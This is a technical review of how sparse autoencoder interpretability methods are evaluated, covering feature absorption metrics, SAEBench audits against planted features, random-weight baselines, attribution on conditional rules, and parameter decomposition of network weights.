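| Absorption | Whether other latents carry a letter that its main latents should represent |
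| RAVEL | Whether changing latents can alter one fact about a city or person and leave the others intact |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes knowledge of dangerous biology but keeps other knowledge |
| Spurious correlation removal | Whether removing latents stops a classifier from relying on an unwanted signal, such as gender |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether removing one concept's latents affects only the detection of that concept |

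The suite exists because researchers had mostly compared autoencoders by reconstruction error at a given L0. Karvonen and colleagues found that this comparison did not reliably predict the other scores. For example, the Gated design recovered more of the model's loss than one variant of the L1 design but had more absorption. They advise against combining the eight results into one number, because the evaluations use different scales and matter for different purposes.

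SAEBench replaces the ablation with a measurement of how much of the probe direction each latent writes. A latent's contribution is its activation multiplied by the cosine similarity between its decoder and the probe. If M is the total contribution of the main latents and A is that of the absorbing latents, the score for a token is

A / (A + M).

A token's score is zero unless the main latents supply less of the probe direction than the original activation contains and the absorbing latents supply at least a set share of it. Mean absorption is the average score over the tokens that the probe classifies correctly. The suite's charts show one minus this average, so higher is better.

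Full absorption is a yes-or-no measure. As *AdaptiveK* (2025) explains, a token counts as fully absorbed if the main latents are inactive and a single other latent, aligned with the probe, supplies most of the letter's signal.

The new version works in every layer and allows for partial absorption and for absorption spread across several latents. Its results still depend on the thresholds, and papers describe different ones. Karvonen and colleagues set no minimum share or cosine similarity and allow any number of absorbing latents. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe the benchmark's rule as allowing at most three absorbing latents, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.1 and together supplying at least 40% of the letter's signal. For full absorption, they require one latent to supply 40%, with a cosine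 similarity of at least 0.025.

The toy examples show how much this can change the result. The table treats the parent latent as the main one and uses inputs where parent and child both have strength 1.

| Toy example | Parent latent supplies | Child latent supplies | Score with no minimum | Score with a 40% minimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full absorption | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Varying parent strength | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
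| Child with parent 95% of the time | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |

The original metric could count only the case in the first row, because the parent latent still fires in the other two. The 40% minimum also makes the score jump. When the main latents don't fire, the score is 0 if the absorbing latents supply 39% of the signal and 1 if they supply 40%.

### Designs that reduce absorption

On Gemma 2 2B, the Matryoshka design had the least absorption of the seven, especially at L0 values from 40 to 200. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* reports an absorption rate of 0.05 at an L0 of 40, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary batch top-k autoencoder. The Matryoshka autoencoder also needed one main latent per letter on average, while the ordinary one needed three. Widening the autoencoders from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents increased absorption in the other designs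 but barely changed it in the Matryoshka design.

But the Matryoshka autoencoder explained two percentage points less of the variance, and training it with five nested sizes took about 50% longer. It may also have more hedging, which an absorption score can't detect because a hedged parent latent still fires whenever the parent feature is present.

*OrtSAE* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) instead discourages latents from pointing in similar directions by penalising high cosine similarity between pairs of them. This targets the direction that the child latent takes over. In the four-feature model, the parent and child decoders have a similarity of 0.71 after full absorption and 0 in the clean solution, so the penalty is lower for the clean solution. Similar penalties failed on the compass example because the wrong directions there were just as far apart as the right ones.

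However, the penalty can also push apart latents whose true directions overlap. *C²R* (2026) criticises it for treating all latents alike, which could destroy rare features too early in training. *C²R* instead adds a penalty based on how latents behave across different inputs, and reports further improvement from combining the two methods.

Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, build the hierarchy into the autoencoder. Each child latent has an assigned parent and can fire only if the parent does, so a parent can't be completely inactive when one of its children fires. They report absorption equal to or lower than that of the best existing designs at many sizes, with lower reconstruction error than a top-k autoencoder. A child assigned to an inactive parent can never fire, so the training procedure moves any child that hasn't fired for more than 10 million tokens to another parent.

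The rule does not fully prevent absorption. A parent latent only has to fire above zero, so the child could still take over most of the parent's direction. A weak firing can also mean little. In one of the paper's examples, a latent for words about time, such as "today" and "morning", fired weakly whenever a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" did, although the two had nothing in common. Each latent also has only one direct parent, so if the parent of a latent for "short" were a latent for adjectives, nothing would stop the "short" latent from absorbing the feature for the letter S.

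### From letters to concept families

Dalili and Mahdavi suspected that some concepts need more than one direction to represent them. For instance, months and weekdays form rings in a language model's activations, and a ring takes at least two dimensions. Their subspace-aware autoencoder therefore arranges its latents in groups that switch on and off together. In the main test on GPT-2 small, it had 4,096 groups of six latents, with 20 groups active per token. It therefore had the same total number of latents (24,576) and the same number active per token (an L0 of 120) as the ordinary autoencoders in the comparison.

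They also extended the absorption test from letters to ten concept families, including weekdays, months, countries, colours and animals. Each family had 4 to 16 members, with examples taken from ordinary text. They trained a linear probe to recognise the family, and the score measured how often the family's main latents failed to represent a member and other latents represented it instead. The WordNet test in *HiPACE* checked for nearly the opposite problem, in which one latent takes over a whole family.

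The table gives mean absorption on GPT-2 small, in percent.

| Design | Letters, L0 60 | Letters, L0 120 | Letters, L0 240 | Families, L0 60 | Families, L0 120 | Families, L0 240 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top-k | 11.6 | 21.7 | 23.1 | 49.2 | 52.7 | 54.3 |
| Batch top-k | 9.1 | 25.3 | 32.4 | 48.8 | 55.2 | 65.9 |
| Matryoshka | 17.9 | 37.5 | 52.1 | 32.0 | 46.4 | 59.4 |
| Subspace-aware | 10.7 | 11.3 | 21.5 | 5.5 | 23.9 | 45.7 |

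The subspace-aware design did best on families at every L0, but its lead on letters was less consistent. With twice as many latents, for example, plain top-k had less absorption on letters at an L0 of 120 (13.2% against 16.6%).

It also reconstructed the model's activations less well. At an L0 of 120, replacing the activations with its reconstructions lost 1.3% of the model's predictive performance, compared with 0.3% or 0.4% for the ordinary designs. Written descriptions were 83.2% accurate at predicting when its groups fired, compared with 86.3% to 88.4% for ordinary latents, perhaps because a group that covers several related things is harder to describe.

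The family scores also favour groups, because the test treats a group of six directions as one unit but scores ordinary latents one at a time. If one direction in a group covered every weekday except Monday and another covered Monday, the score would show no absorption, but the test would penalise two ordinary latents for doing the same thing. Shrinking the groups from six directions to two raised family absorption from 23.9% to 43.4%, which could mean either that larger groups represent families better or that they hide more absorption.

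A second test allowed each method six decoder directions. A simple classifier could tell which member of a family was present 86.2% of the time from the activations of one group selected to detect that family, compared with 68.9% for the best ordinary design. Groups therefore keep useful information about a family's members together, though this test doesn't measure absorption directly.

Dalili and Mahdavi also compared their subspace-aware design with a published ReLU autoencoder for the larger model Mistral-7B. Their design had lower mean absorption on letters (25.9% against 66.1%) and lower full absorption (4.4% against 17.0%), and here it also reconstructed slightly better. But the two autoencoders differed in width, training data and L0 (80 against 285), so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the groups.

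### Why the scores are hard to compare

Two of the patterns from Gemma reversed on GPT-2. Matryoshka had the most absorption on letters instead of the least, and absorption mostly rose with L0 instead of falling. On families, however, Matryoshka was the best of the three ordinary designs at the two lower L0 values, which a ranking based only on letters would not show.

Karvonen and colleagues found that scores that depend on labelled concepts also showed different patterns on Pythia-160M than on Gemma. They suspect that small models represent concepts such as spelling less robustly. GPT-2 small is close to Pythia-160M in size, so this could explain why the letter results are unusual, but no experiment has isolated the cause.

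Mean absorption can also be lower than full absorption, even though a fully absorbed token should have a score of 1 and raise the mean accordingly. For plain top-k on GPT-2 at an L0 of 60, full absorption was 22.0% and mean absorption only 11.6%. The likely reason is that the mean excludes absorbing latents with a cosine similarity below 0.1, while full absorption includes them down to 0.025. Most of the absorbing latents that Chanin and colleagues found in Gemma had similarities between 0.05 and 0.15, and the 0.1 cutoff falls in the middle of that range.

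The original metric probably underestimates absorption because it requires one latent to have a much larger effect than all the others, so it misses tokens where information about the letter is spread over several latents. SAEBench can count those cases, but without the ablation it can't show whether the model uses the signal it measures. kubadvorak argues in *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?* that the standard metric reports too much absorption for a feature that is spread over many latents and has no effect on the model's behaviour. The evidence is a small effect in one property, which is a reason to check the metric but not to reject it.

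A low score can also mean that an autoencoder has no good latents for the letter. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, the main latents of the ReLU autoencoders with an L0 below about 50 fired on only 9 to 70% of a letter's tokens, and no other latent absorbed the tokens they missed. Suppose the probe recognises 100 tokens that start with S, and two autoencoders treat them as follows.

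| | Main latents fire | Another latent absorbs the S | No latent represents the S | Absorption rate | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autoencoder A | 90 | 10 | 0 | 10% | 90% |
| Autoencoder B | 30 | 2 | 68 | 2% | 30% |

Autoencoder B has the better absorption rate but is far worse at detecting the letter. A similar pattern might explain why some GPT-2 scores were lowest at the lowest L0, but the published scores don't include the recall needed to check. Reporting recall alongside the absorption rate would reveal such cases. Calibrating the thresholds is harder, because nobody knows the true amount of absorption in an autoencoder trained on a language model.

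## Checking benchmark scores against planted features

Researchers can use planted data to calibrate the scores they compute on language models. They train autoencoders on data with known features, score them as if the features were unknown, and check whether the autoencoders that recovered the features better also score higher. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, May 2026) did this for three SAEBench evaluations: sparse probing, targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal. Automated interpretability and RAVEL need real text or a real language model, so they can't run on artificial activations. Chanin had helped build both SAEBench and SynthSAEBench, so this was partly an audit of Chanin's own work.

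### Autoencoders of known quality

Chanin scored the 35 autoencoders trained on SynthSAEBench (five designs at seven L0 levels) and three degraded versions of one JumpReLU autoencoder. The first degraded version had random weights. The second also had random weights, but with a threshold that let about 25 latents fire per input, as in the original. The third kept its trained weights but had its decoder directions shuffled among the latents, so each latent fired on the same inputs as before but added an unrelated direction to the reconstruction.

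For the other extreme, Chanin built a perfect oracle by hand. Its decoder contains the directions of the 4,096 most common planted features, and its latents match those features' true strengths. Its MCC and F1 are therefore both 1, and a valid score should rank it at or near the top.

### Probing for single features and Boolean mixes

The probing test has 92 tasks. Some test whether a single planted feature is firing, and others test for a Boolean combination of two or three features, such as "(A and B) or C". Chanin included the combinations because a human concept, such as "the letter L", may correspond to several features.

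For each task, a k-sparse probe is trained on up to 1,024 examples, half of them positive, and tested on up to 3,000 new ones. Chanin assumed that an autoencoder with 4,096 latents learns roughly the 4,096 most common features, so tasks about the other 12,288 serve as negative controls. Better autoencoders should have no particular advantage on features that none of them represents.

The table gives the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the planted-feature scores across the trained autoencoders. The correlation is +1 if both put the autoencoders in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and near 0 if the orders are unrelated.

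| Probe task | MCC, k = 1 | MCC, k = 4 | MCC, k = 16 | F1, k = 16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single feature, covered | +0.70 | +0.76 | +0.49 | −0.22 |
| Boolean mix, all covered | +0.48 | +0.68 | +0.87 | +0.51 |
| Boolean mix, partly covered | +0.55 | +0.65 | +0.82 | +0.46 |
| Single feature, not covered | +0.01 | +0.23 | +0.19 | −0.37 |
| Boolean mix, not covered | −0.29 | −0.41 | −0.22 | −0.53 |

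Probing therefore tracks MCC fairly well on covered features. Small differences in the table mean little, because 35 pairs of unrelated scores would typically show a correlation of about 0.17, positive or negative, by chance.

The single-feature tasks become less informative at k = 16 because they are too easy. Almost every trained autoencoder scores above 99%, although their MCCs differ widely. The Boolean tasks are harder and still distinguish between the autoencoders.

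The negative controls worked less well on other planted data. When Chanin made features fire more often or vary more in strength, the correlation for uncovered single features rose to about +0.7. According to Chanin, this happens because a probe can then detect an uncovered feature through latents for features correlated with it.

### Why mixes need more latents

A clean dictionary needs three latents for "(A and B) or C". If each fires at strength 1, a linear probe can answer correctly by checking whether A + B + 2C is above 1.5. With fewer latents, the probe cannot classify every input correctly. Suppose A and B each fire on 30% of inputs, C fires on 5%, and all three are independent. With equal numbers of positive and negative examples, the best possible accuracy is as follows.

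| Latents allowed | Best rule | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A | 76% |
| 2 | A or C | 88% |
| 3 | (A and B) or C | 100% |

With a trained autoencoder, detecting a mix of three parents may take more than three latents. If each parent's four children had all absorbed it, detecting one parent would take four latents and detecting the mix would take 12. This could explain why the Boolean tasks agree best with MCC at k = 16.

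At k = 1, the wrong dictionary can outscore the oracle. A single ReLU latent can compute A + B + 2C − 1.5, so it fires exactly when the mix is true and scores 100%, while the oracle scores 76%. But A, B and C are separate planted features that only the probe's label combines, so the high-scoring latent is a learned composite. A good score on a Boolean task shows that the latents contain the information needed to compute the mix, but not that they recover a planted composite.

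### What probing misses

Sparse probing uses a latent's activations but not its decoder direction. Chanin showed how much this omission matters by shuffling the decoder of a Gemma Scope autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B.

| Evaluation | Original | Shuffled decoder | Random weights, same L0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse probing, k = 5 | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
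| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

The shuffled autoencoder got the same probing and automated interpretability scores as the original. In the four-feature absorption model, the child latent fires on exactly the right inputs but writes the parent and child directions together, and a probe for the child would not detect this.

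Probing tracks MCC even though MCC depends only on decoder directions, probably because training usually improves the encoder and decoder together. Both scores can also stay high when a latent has weak false firings, since a probe can set its own threshold to exclude them and MCC doesn't count firings. F1 penalises every false firing, which may be why it agrees less well with probing.

### Two evaluations that failed

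Targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal both change the latents and measure the effect, so they do depend on the decoder. They failed the audit for other reasons.

For targeted probe perturbation, Chanin used 60 groups of four sibling features from the planted trees and trained one probe for each sibling. The test switches off the N latents that most damage one sibling's probe, then computes

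score = that probe's loss of accuracy − the other three probes' average loss.

If the chosen probe loses 30 percentage points and the others lose 5 on average, the score is 0.25. At the standard setting of N = 10, the score was almost uncorrelated with MCC (−0.03) and strongly negatively correlated with F1 (−0.69). Its correlation with MCC was higher (+0.42) for groups the autoencoders should not have covered, so it may reflect mixtures of covered and uncovered features.

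Spurious correlation removal uses a target feature T and an unwanted feature S. A probe for T is trained only on inputs that contain both features or neither, so it can learn to rely on S. The test then switches off the N latents most associated with S, and the score is the fraction of the lost accuracy that this recovers. If the biased probe is 60% accurate on balanced data, a probe trained without the bias is 90% accurate, and switching off the latents raises the biased probe's accuracy to 75%, the score is 0.5.

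With N = 10, this score correlated with MCC at +0.65, but 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders outscored the perfect oracle. The correlation fell to −0.15 at N = 100 and −0.64 at N = 500, where better autoencoders tended to score worse.

The fixed number of latents may be part of the problem. The oracle represents S with one latent, so switching off ten also removes nine other features. A trained autoencoder may have spread S over several latents, in which case switching off ten does less unrelated damage. At N = 500, the test switches off about an eighth of the dictionary.

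Chanin also repeated the test on three altered versions of the planted data, where the correlation at N = 10 ranged from +0.90 to −0.10. Each correlation comes from only five trained autoencoders, so chance alone typically moves it by about 0.5. The oracle's low rank and the reversal at large N are stronger evidence against the score than this variation.

On Gemma 2 2B with N = 500, scores on both evaluations also fell as training went on, as if training made an autoencoder worse. Chanin recommends against using either evaluation.

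### Noise between repeated runs

Chanin scored the same Gemma Scope autoencoder five times with different random seeds. The scores varied by 0.3% of their average for sparse probing with k = 5, 4.4% for spurious correlation removal with N = 10, and 39% for targeted probe perturbation with N = 10.

By Chanin's formula, the scores of two autoencoders, each scored once, must differ by about 3.9 standard deviations for the difference to be reliable. For targeted probe perturbation, this means a difference of about 0.04, which is larger than the average score of 0.025. The most dependable evaluation was a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five. At k = 5, a difference of 0.008 is enough on this version, but it still had trouble separating four variants of the Matryoshka design.

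### The missing calibration of absorption

Chanin left out the absorption metric because it diagnoses one specific fault and isn't meant to measure overall quality. That is a fair reason in an audit of general quality scores, but it means the audit didn't check the SAEBench score most directly concerned with merged features.

No other published work seems to have calibrated the language-model absorption score on planted data either. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* measures absorption directly from the planted features' firings, without computing that score. *HiPACE* tests its own threshold and distinguishes three things that researchers call absorption: a dictionary that keeps only the parent direction, a child latent that fails to fire on a particular input, and a latent that does not fire on some members of its concept. The language-model score is meant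 to detect the third, so agreement with *HiPACE*'s threshold would not validate it.

The original metric can't run on artificial activations because it measures effects on a language model's answer. The SAEBench version could, since it needs only a probe, the activations and the decoder. The hand-built solutions in the proof by Chanin and colleagues would make a good test, because their degree of absorption, δ, is known. On an input with both features at strength 1, the parent latent supplies 1 − δ of the parent direction and the child latent supplies δ. The score should therefore be

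δ / (δ + 1 − δ) = δ,

if the probe points exactly along the parent direction and the metric sets no minimum share.

A real probe may not point exactly that way. The child's presence is evidence that the parent is present, so a trained probe may lean towards the child. If it leans by 10 degrees, a perfectly clean child latent seems to supply some of the parent's signal, and the score on inputs with both features is

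sin 10° / (sin 10° + cos 10°) ≈ 0.15.

This would be a false alarm. The 40% minimum that Dalili and Mahdavi describe would remove it, but would also give real absorption with δ below 0.4 a score of zero. Running the metric on the oracle and on dictionaries with known δ would show how large these errors are.

### Comparing trained autoencoders with random ones

We can also check a score without planted features by seeing how well an autoencoder does when it can't learn properly. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tried this on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B by fixing parts of each autoencoder at random values before training. The table gives results for batch top-k autoencoders at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160.

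| Version | Variance explained | Probing, k = 1 | Probing, k = 5 | RAVEL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept close to its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Decoder fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Guessing gives a probing score of 0.50, so with k = 1 the autoencoder with a random decoder achieved 87% of the trained one's improvement over guessing. In automated interpretability, the version kept close to its random start scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained one. Some of the tens of thousands of latents will match a concept by chance, so a good probing score is weak evidence that training found the right features.

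The paper's claim that these baselines match trained autoencoders is too strong. The trained version explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and scored significantly higher on probing with k = 1 in 21 and on RAVEL in 20, even with only three training runs per version.

The baselines are also partly learned. In the one that keeps the decoder close to its random start, each decoder direction must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its initial direction, so it can turn by up to 37 degrees. A latent can then reach a similarity of 0.6 with a feature direction that was perpendicular to its starting point, which is far above chance in 2,304 dimensions. When the decoder is fixed, the encoder can still learn when latents should fire, and probing measures only that. The fixed encoder is therefore the most relevant baseline for probing, and its deficit at k = 1 is larger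 (0.08 compared with 0.03).

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* recommends training all three baselines alongside any new design and reporting the gap on each score separately. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* applies the same idea to agreement between training runs. In some runs with limited compute, reconstruction seemed to have converged, but the similarity between decoder directions from different runs was within 1.5% of that expected from random dictionaries.

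Such checks are still necessary with planted data. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* trained four designs on SynthSAEBench. Matryoshka recovered the features worst, with an average best similarity of 0.31 at an L0 of 20, and plain top-k did best, with 0.64. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found Matryoshka the best of their five designs, which did not include plain top-k. Both teams used the same planted features, so the reversal must come from differences in training or scoring. One team's ranking of designs may therefore not hold under another team's settings.

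## Attribution on planted conditional rules

Most of the scores described so far check which direction a latent writes and when it fires. Attribution methods trace an outcome to its causes, such as a latent's firing to parts of the input or a model's answer to its latents. The original absorption metric used an attribution method called integrated gradients to find the latent with the largest effect on the answer. Identifying the conditional rule a latent follows is harder, because the rule also includes how the conditions combine.

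### Two inputs and three rules

Suppose a latent depends on two inputs, A and B, each of which is either off (0) or on (1). Both are on in the example being explained, and both are off in the baseline. The latent follows one of three rules: "A and B", "A or B", or the sum 0.5A + 0.5B. All three give an activation of 1 when both inputs are on and 0 when both are off.

| Rule | Loss from removing one input | Gain from adding one to the baseline | Shapley value of each input | Integrated gradients for each input | Interaction |
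| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 |
| A or B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Half A plus half B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The Shapley value, from game theory, averages an input's contribution over every order in which the inputs could be switched on. Two inputs have only two possible orders, so the Shapley value is the average of the loss and the gain in the table.

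Integrated gradients raises both inputs from 0 to 1 together and averages the slope for each input along the way. If we write "A and B" as the product ab, the slope for a is b, which rises from 0 to 1 and averages 0.5. If we write "A or B" as a + b − ab, the slope for a is 1 − b, which falls from 1 to 0 and also averages 0.5.

Refined versions of these methods would still give the two inputs equal credit. The activation changes by 1 in total, and the inputs play identical roles, so any method that divides the whole change fairly must give each input half.

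The interaction is the joint effect minus the two separate effects:

f(both) − f(A alone) − f(B alone) + f(neither).

This equals the loss from removing an input minus the gain from adding it. The Shapley value averages those two numbers, so it discards their difference, which identifies the rule.

### Interactions in clean and composite latents

Identifying the rule still differs from labelling the latent. The table applies the formula to five latents, mostly from earlier examples. Their encoders have no biases except where the conjunction requires one.

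| Latent | A alone | B alone | Both | Interaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean latent for A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| North-east latent in the compass example | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Correctly recovered conjunction | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Correctly recovered disjunction | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Absorbed parent latent (A is the parent, B the child) | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The north-east latent is a learned composite, but it adds its two inputs, so it has the same interaction as a clean latent. The absorbed parent latent follows the rule "A and not B", which has the same interaction as "A or B". The separate effects distinguish both pairs, so a test should record the whole row. The row only describes the latent's behaviour, so the researcher still has to compare that behaviour with what was planted.

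Comparing attributions across inputs could expose a latent that responds to two unrelated rules. As a hypothetical example, suppose a latent fires when "A and B" holds and also when "C and D" holds. On an input with only A and B on, removing A, B, C and D in turn lowers the latent's activation by 1, 1, 0 and 0. On an input with only C and D on, the drops are 0, 0, 1 and 1. If the two kinds of input are equally common, the average drop is 0.5 for every feature, and the averages don't show that the latent depends on two separate pairs. Clustering the inputs by their attributions would reveal the two groups.

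This approach resembles the clustering that Norrenbrock and colleagues used to separate birds from cars. But the approach has two weaknesses. When all four inputs are on, removing any one of them has no effect, because the other pair keeps the latent firing. A clean latent for dogs might also form two clusters, one for labradors and one for poodles, so whether two clusters count as a merge depends on the answer key.

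### Logic gates in circuits

Several experiments have tested attribution on rules or mechanisms that are at least partly known. None scored a method on labelling features as clean or composite, so they provide only indirect evidence about that task.

The work closest to the two-input example concerns circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a particular task. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) classifies connections in a circuit as parts of AND, OR or ADDER gates and compares two interventions. Noising starts from a normal run and replaces one activation with its value from a run on altered text. Denoising starts from the altered run and restores one normal activation. Noising corresponds to removing an input, and denoising corresponds to adding one to the baseline.

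Noising finds both inputs of an AND gate but can miss those of an OR gate, because the remaining input keeps the gate on. Denoising does the reverse, and both interventions find the inputs of ADDER gates. The researchers therefore label a connection AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising does, and ADDER if both do.

Most methods for finding circuits use noising alone. If such a method tests connections one at a time and deletes those that seem unnecessary, it deletes whichever input of an OR gate it tests first and keeps the other, which has then become essential. A method that estimates every effect at once from gradients misses both inputs. Chen and colleagues also built a one-layer transformer containing all three gates, and report that the methods behaved as predicted on it.

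They then checked the labels on GPT-2 small, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the model should answer "Mary". For AND gates, removing two connections changed the output about as much as removing one. For OR gates, removing one connection changed the output little. For ADDER gates, removing two had a much larger effect than removing one.

The OR result follows partly from the labelling rule, since a connection is labelled OR only if it seemed unimportant when noised alone. The comparison between one and two removals is better evidence, particularly for separating AND from ADDER. The labels also depend on how many connections each intervention keeps. If noising keeps many more than denoising, some ADDER connections are labelled AND, so the researchers kept the numbers about equal.

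In this circuit, OR gates almost always joined components with the same function, apparently as backups for each other, while AND gates usually joined components with different functions. An OR gate in a real network therefore doesn't necessarily merge unrelated concepts.

### Splitting a network's weights

Parameter decomposition applies attribution to a network's weights instead of its activations. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, which splits all of a network's weights θ into components P₁, P₂ and so on, each the size of the whole network. Training aims for components that add up to the original weights and are each simple, with only a few needed for any one input.

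For each input, the method first estimates how much every component matters:

A_c = √(average over outputs of (gradient of the output with respect to θ · P_c)²).

It then runs the network with only the highest-scoring components and trains them to reproduce the original output. A separate penalty favours low-rank components. A rank-one matrix reads from one direction and writes to one direction, and a higher-rank matrix combines several such operations.

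Braun and colleagues argue that a good decomposition would have separate mechanisms for "cat" and "car", and would have one for "cat or car" only if the network had machinery dedicated to that combination. This is the distinction between learned and planted composites, applied to computations instead of directions.

Their loss can nevertheless favour merging. In its ideal form, an active component of rank r costs αr + log₂C bits, where C is the number of components and α is the cost per unit of rank. Suppose two rank-one mechanisms are active together on a share q of inputs and exactly one is active on a share s. Merging them saves log₂C bits whenever both are active, but wastes α bits whenever only one is. It therefore lowers the cost if

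q log₂C > sα.

With 1,024 components and α at 10 bits, merging two mechanisms lowers the loss when they are active together more often than apart, even if the network computes them separately.

### Where the first method succeeded and failed

The first test used the toy model of superposition by Elhage and colleagues. Each input feature uses one column of the weight matrix, so the correct decomposition has one component per column. The average best cosine similarity between the components and the true columns was 0.998 with five features in two dimensions and 0.996 with 40 features in ten dimensions. The components were about 11% too small in the five-feature model and 7% too small in the 40-feature model, a form of shrinkage.

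A harder model had 100 input features but only 50 neurons, and it learned to approximate x + ReLU(x) for each feature. The method found components for the individual features even though each neuron helped to compute several of them. The researchers tested whether the components were separate by switching off random halves of them. The output usually changed little if the active feature's component stayed on and a lot if it didn't. But some components also carried part of a second feature's computation, so switching them off disrupted that computation too.

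Each feature was active on 1% of inputs, so an average input contained one active feature. Braun and colleagues set the average number of active components to 1.28 to allow for inputs with more features. That setting split some computations across several components. Lowering the number to 1 reduced the splitting, but more components then carried two complete computations. Autoencoders blend features for a similar reason when their L0 is too low.

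Splitting the 50 neurons between two layers produced more double components. Restricting every component to rank one in each layer prevented the complete merges, because one rank-one matrix can't carry out both computations. The restriction also almost eliminated the spreading at 1.28. However, it assumes that the true mechanisms have rank one.

The researchers also wrote the weights of another network by hand. It had four switches, each on for 5% of inputs, and added a different curve to the output for each switch that was on. This is the most direct test of planted conditional rules, because every weight in the network belonged to one known rule. The researchers show one example, which they describe as cherry-picked from many runs. In it, each component mostly captured one curve, but some weights ended up in the wrong component. Small changes in the training settings caused large failures.

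### Testing components by random removal

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced the gradient estimates and the fixed number of active components. Gradients can be misleading when an output is saturated. In the two-input example, if "A or B" is satisfied, the gradient for each input is zero even though removing both inputs would switch the latent off.

The new method splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces called subcomponents. For every input, a small network predicts each subcomponent's causal importance g, from 0 to 1. The method then multiplies the subcomponent by a random number between g and 1, so a subcomponent with g = 0 can be scaled down by any amount and one with g = 1 is unchanged. It trains the whole network to keep its original output under this scaling. A penalty on g keeps the number of subcomponents marked as important as small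 as possible.

The random removals test many combinations but don't identify the rule. Two subcomponents both get an importance of 1 whether both are needed, as in an "and", or their effects simply add. If either is enough, as in an "or", marking one satisfies every test, so the penalty leaves the other unmarked. The method would then report only half of the "or", like the search that deletes connections one at a time.

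On the toy models of superposition, the subcomponents matched the true columns with a similarity of 1.000 and almost no shrinkage. Bushnaq and colleagues then made the task harder by inserting an identity matrix between the two halves of the model. With five features in two dimensions, the correct decomposition has five subcomponents for the features and two for the identity matrix, which has rank two. The method found those seven, while the earlier method failed on this model.

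This is a rare test of whether a method splits a mechanism that should stay whole. All five features pass through the extra matrix, so a method could wrongly divide it into five feature-specific parts. The new method found two subcomponents, which were active together on almost every input. The researchers themselves grouped the two into one mechanism, using the known answer.

The same question arose for the output weights of the model with 100 features and 50 neurons. The first method had divided them into about 100 components, one per feature. The new method found 50 subcomponents that were active together for every feature, in effect one large mechanism. Bushnaq and colleagues concluded that the earlier decomposition was wrong, probably because of a poor choice for the number of active components. However, they had been unsure of the right answer beforehand, so this result can't count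 as recovery of a planted composite. When the importance penalty was too high, the new method also split the output weights into roughly one subcomponent per feature.

*Local loss landscape decomposition*, another method from 2025, also looks for directions in the weights that matter on only a few inputs. It reconstructs the gradients for individual inputs instead of the weights, as *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains.

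### From toy models to a language model

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) extended parameter decomposition to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split its 24 main weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents. About 10,000 of these remained in use, and 205 were active on an average token. They removed supposedly unimportant subcomponents at random and also searched for the combinations whose removal would do the most damage.

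Some subcomponents seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, one when the activations pointed strongly along the direction the subcomponent read and the other when they pointed strongly against it. Comparing attributions across inputs might expose this kind of merge, because averaging over all inputs would mix the two computations.

Such merges can happen even when each subcomponent is limited to rank one. If two mechanisms write in the same direction, their sum still has rank one. If they are also active on different inputs, merging them doesn't change the total importance, because each input needs one active subcomponent either way. Bushnaq and colleagues illustrate this with a theoretical network of 64 circuits, only one of which is active at a time. Groups of eight share source or target neurons, so a single rank-one subcomponent can replace each group without increasing the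 total importance.

They therefore added a penalty on how often a subcomponent is important. For a subcomponent with full importance on n tokens in a batch, it is proportional to

n log₂(1 + n).

Two subcomponents important on 100 tokens each have a total penalty of about 1,332. A merged subcomponent important on all 200 has a penalty of about 1,530, or 15% more, so keeping them separate now gives a lower loss. Splitting one genuine mechanism into two half-strength copies would double its penalty to about 3,060, because both copies would be needed on all 200 tokens.

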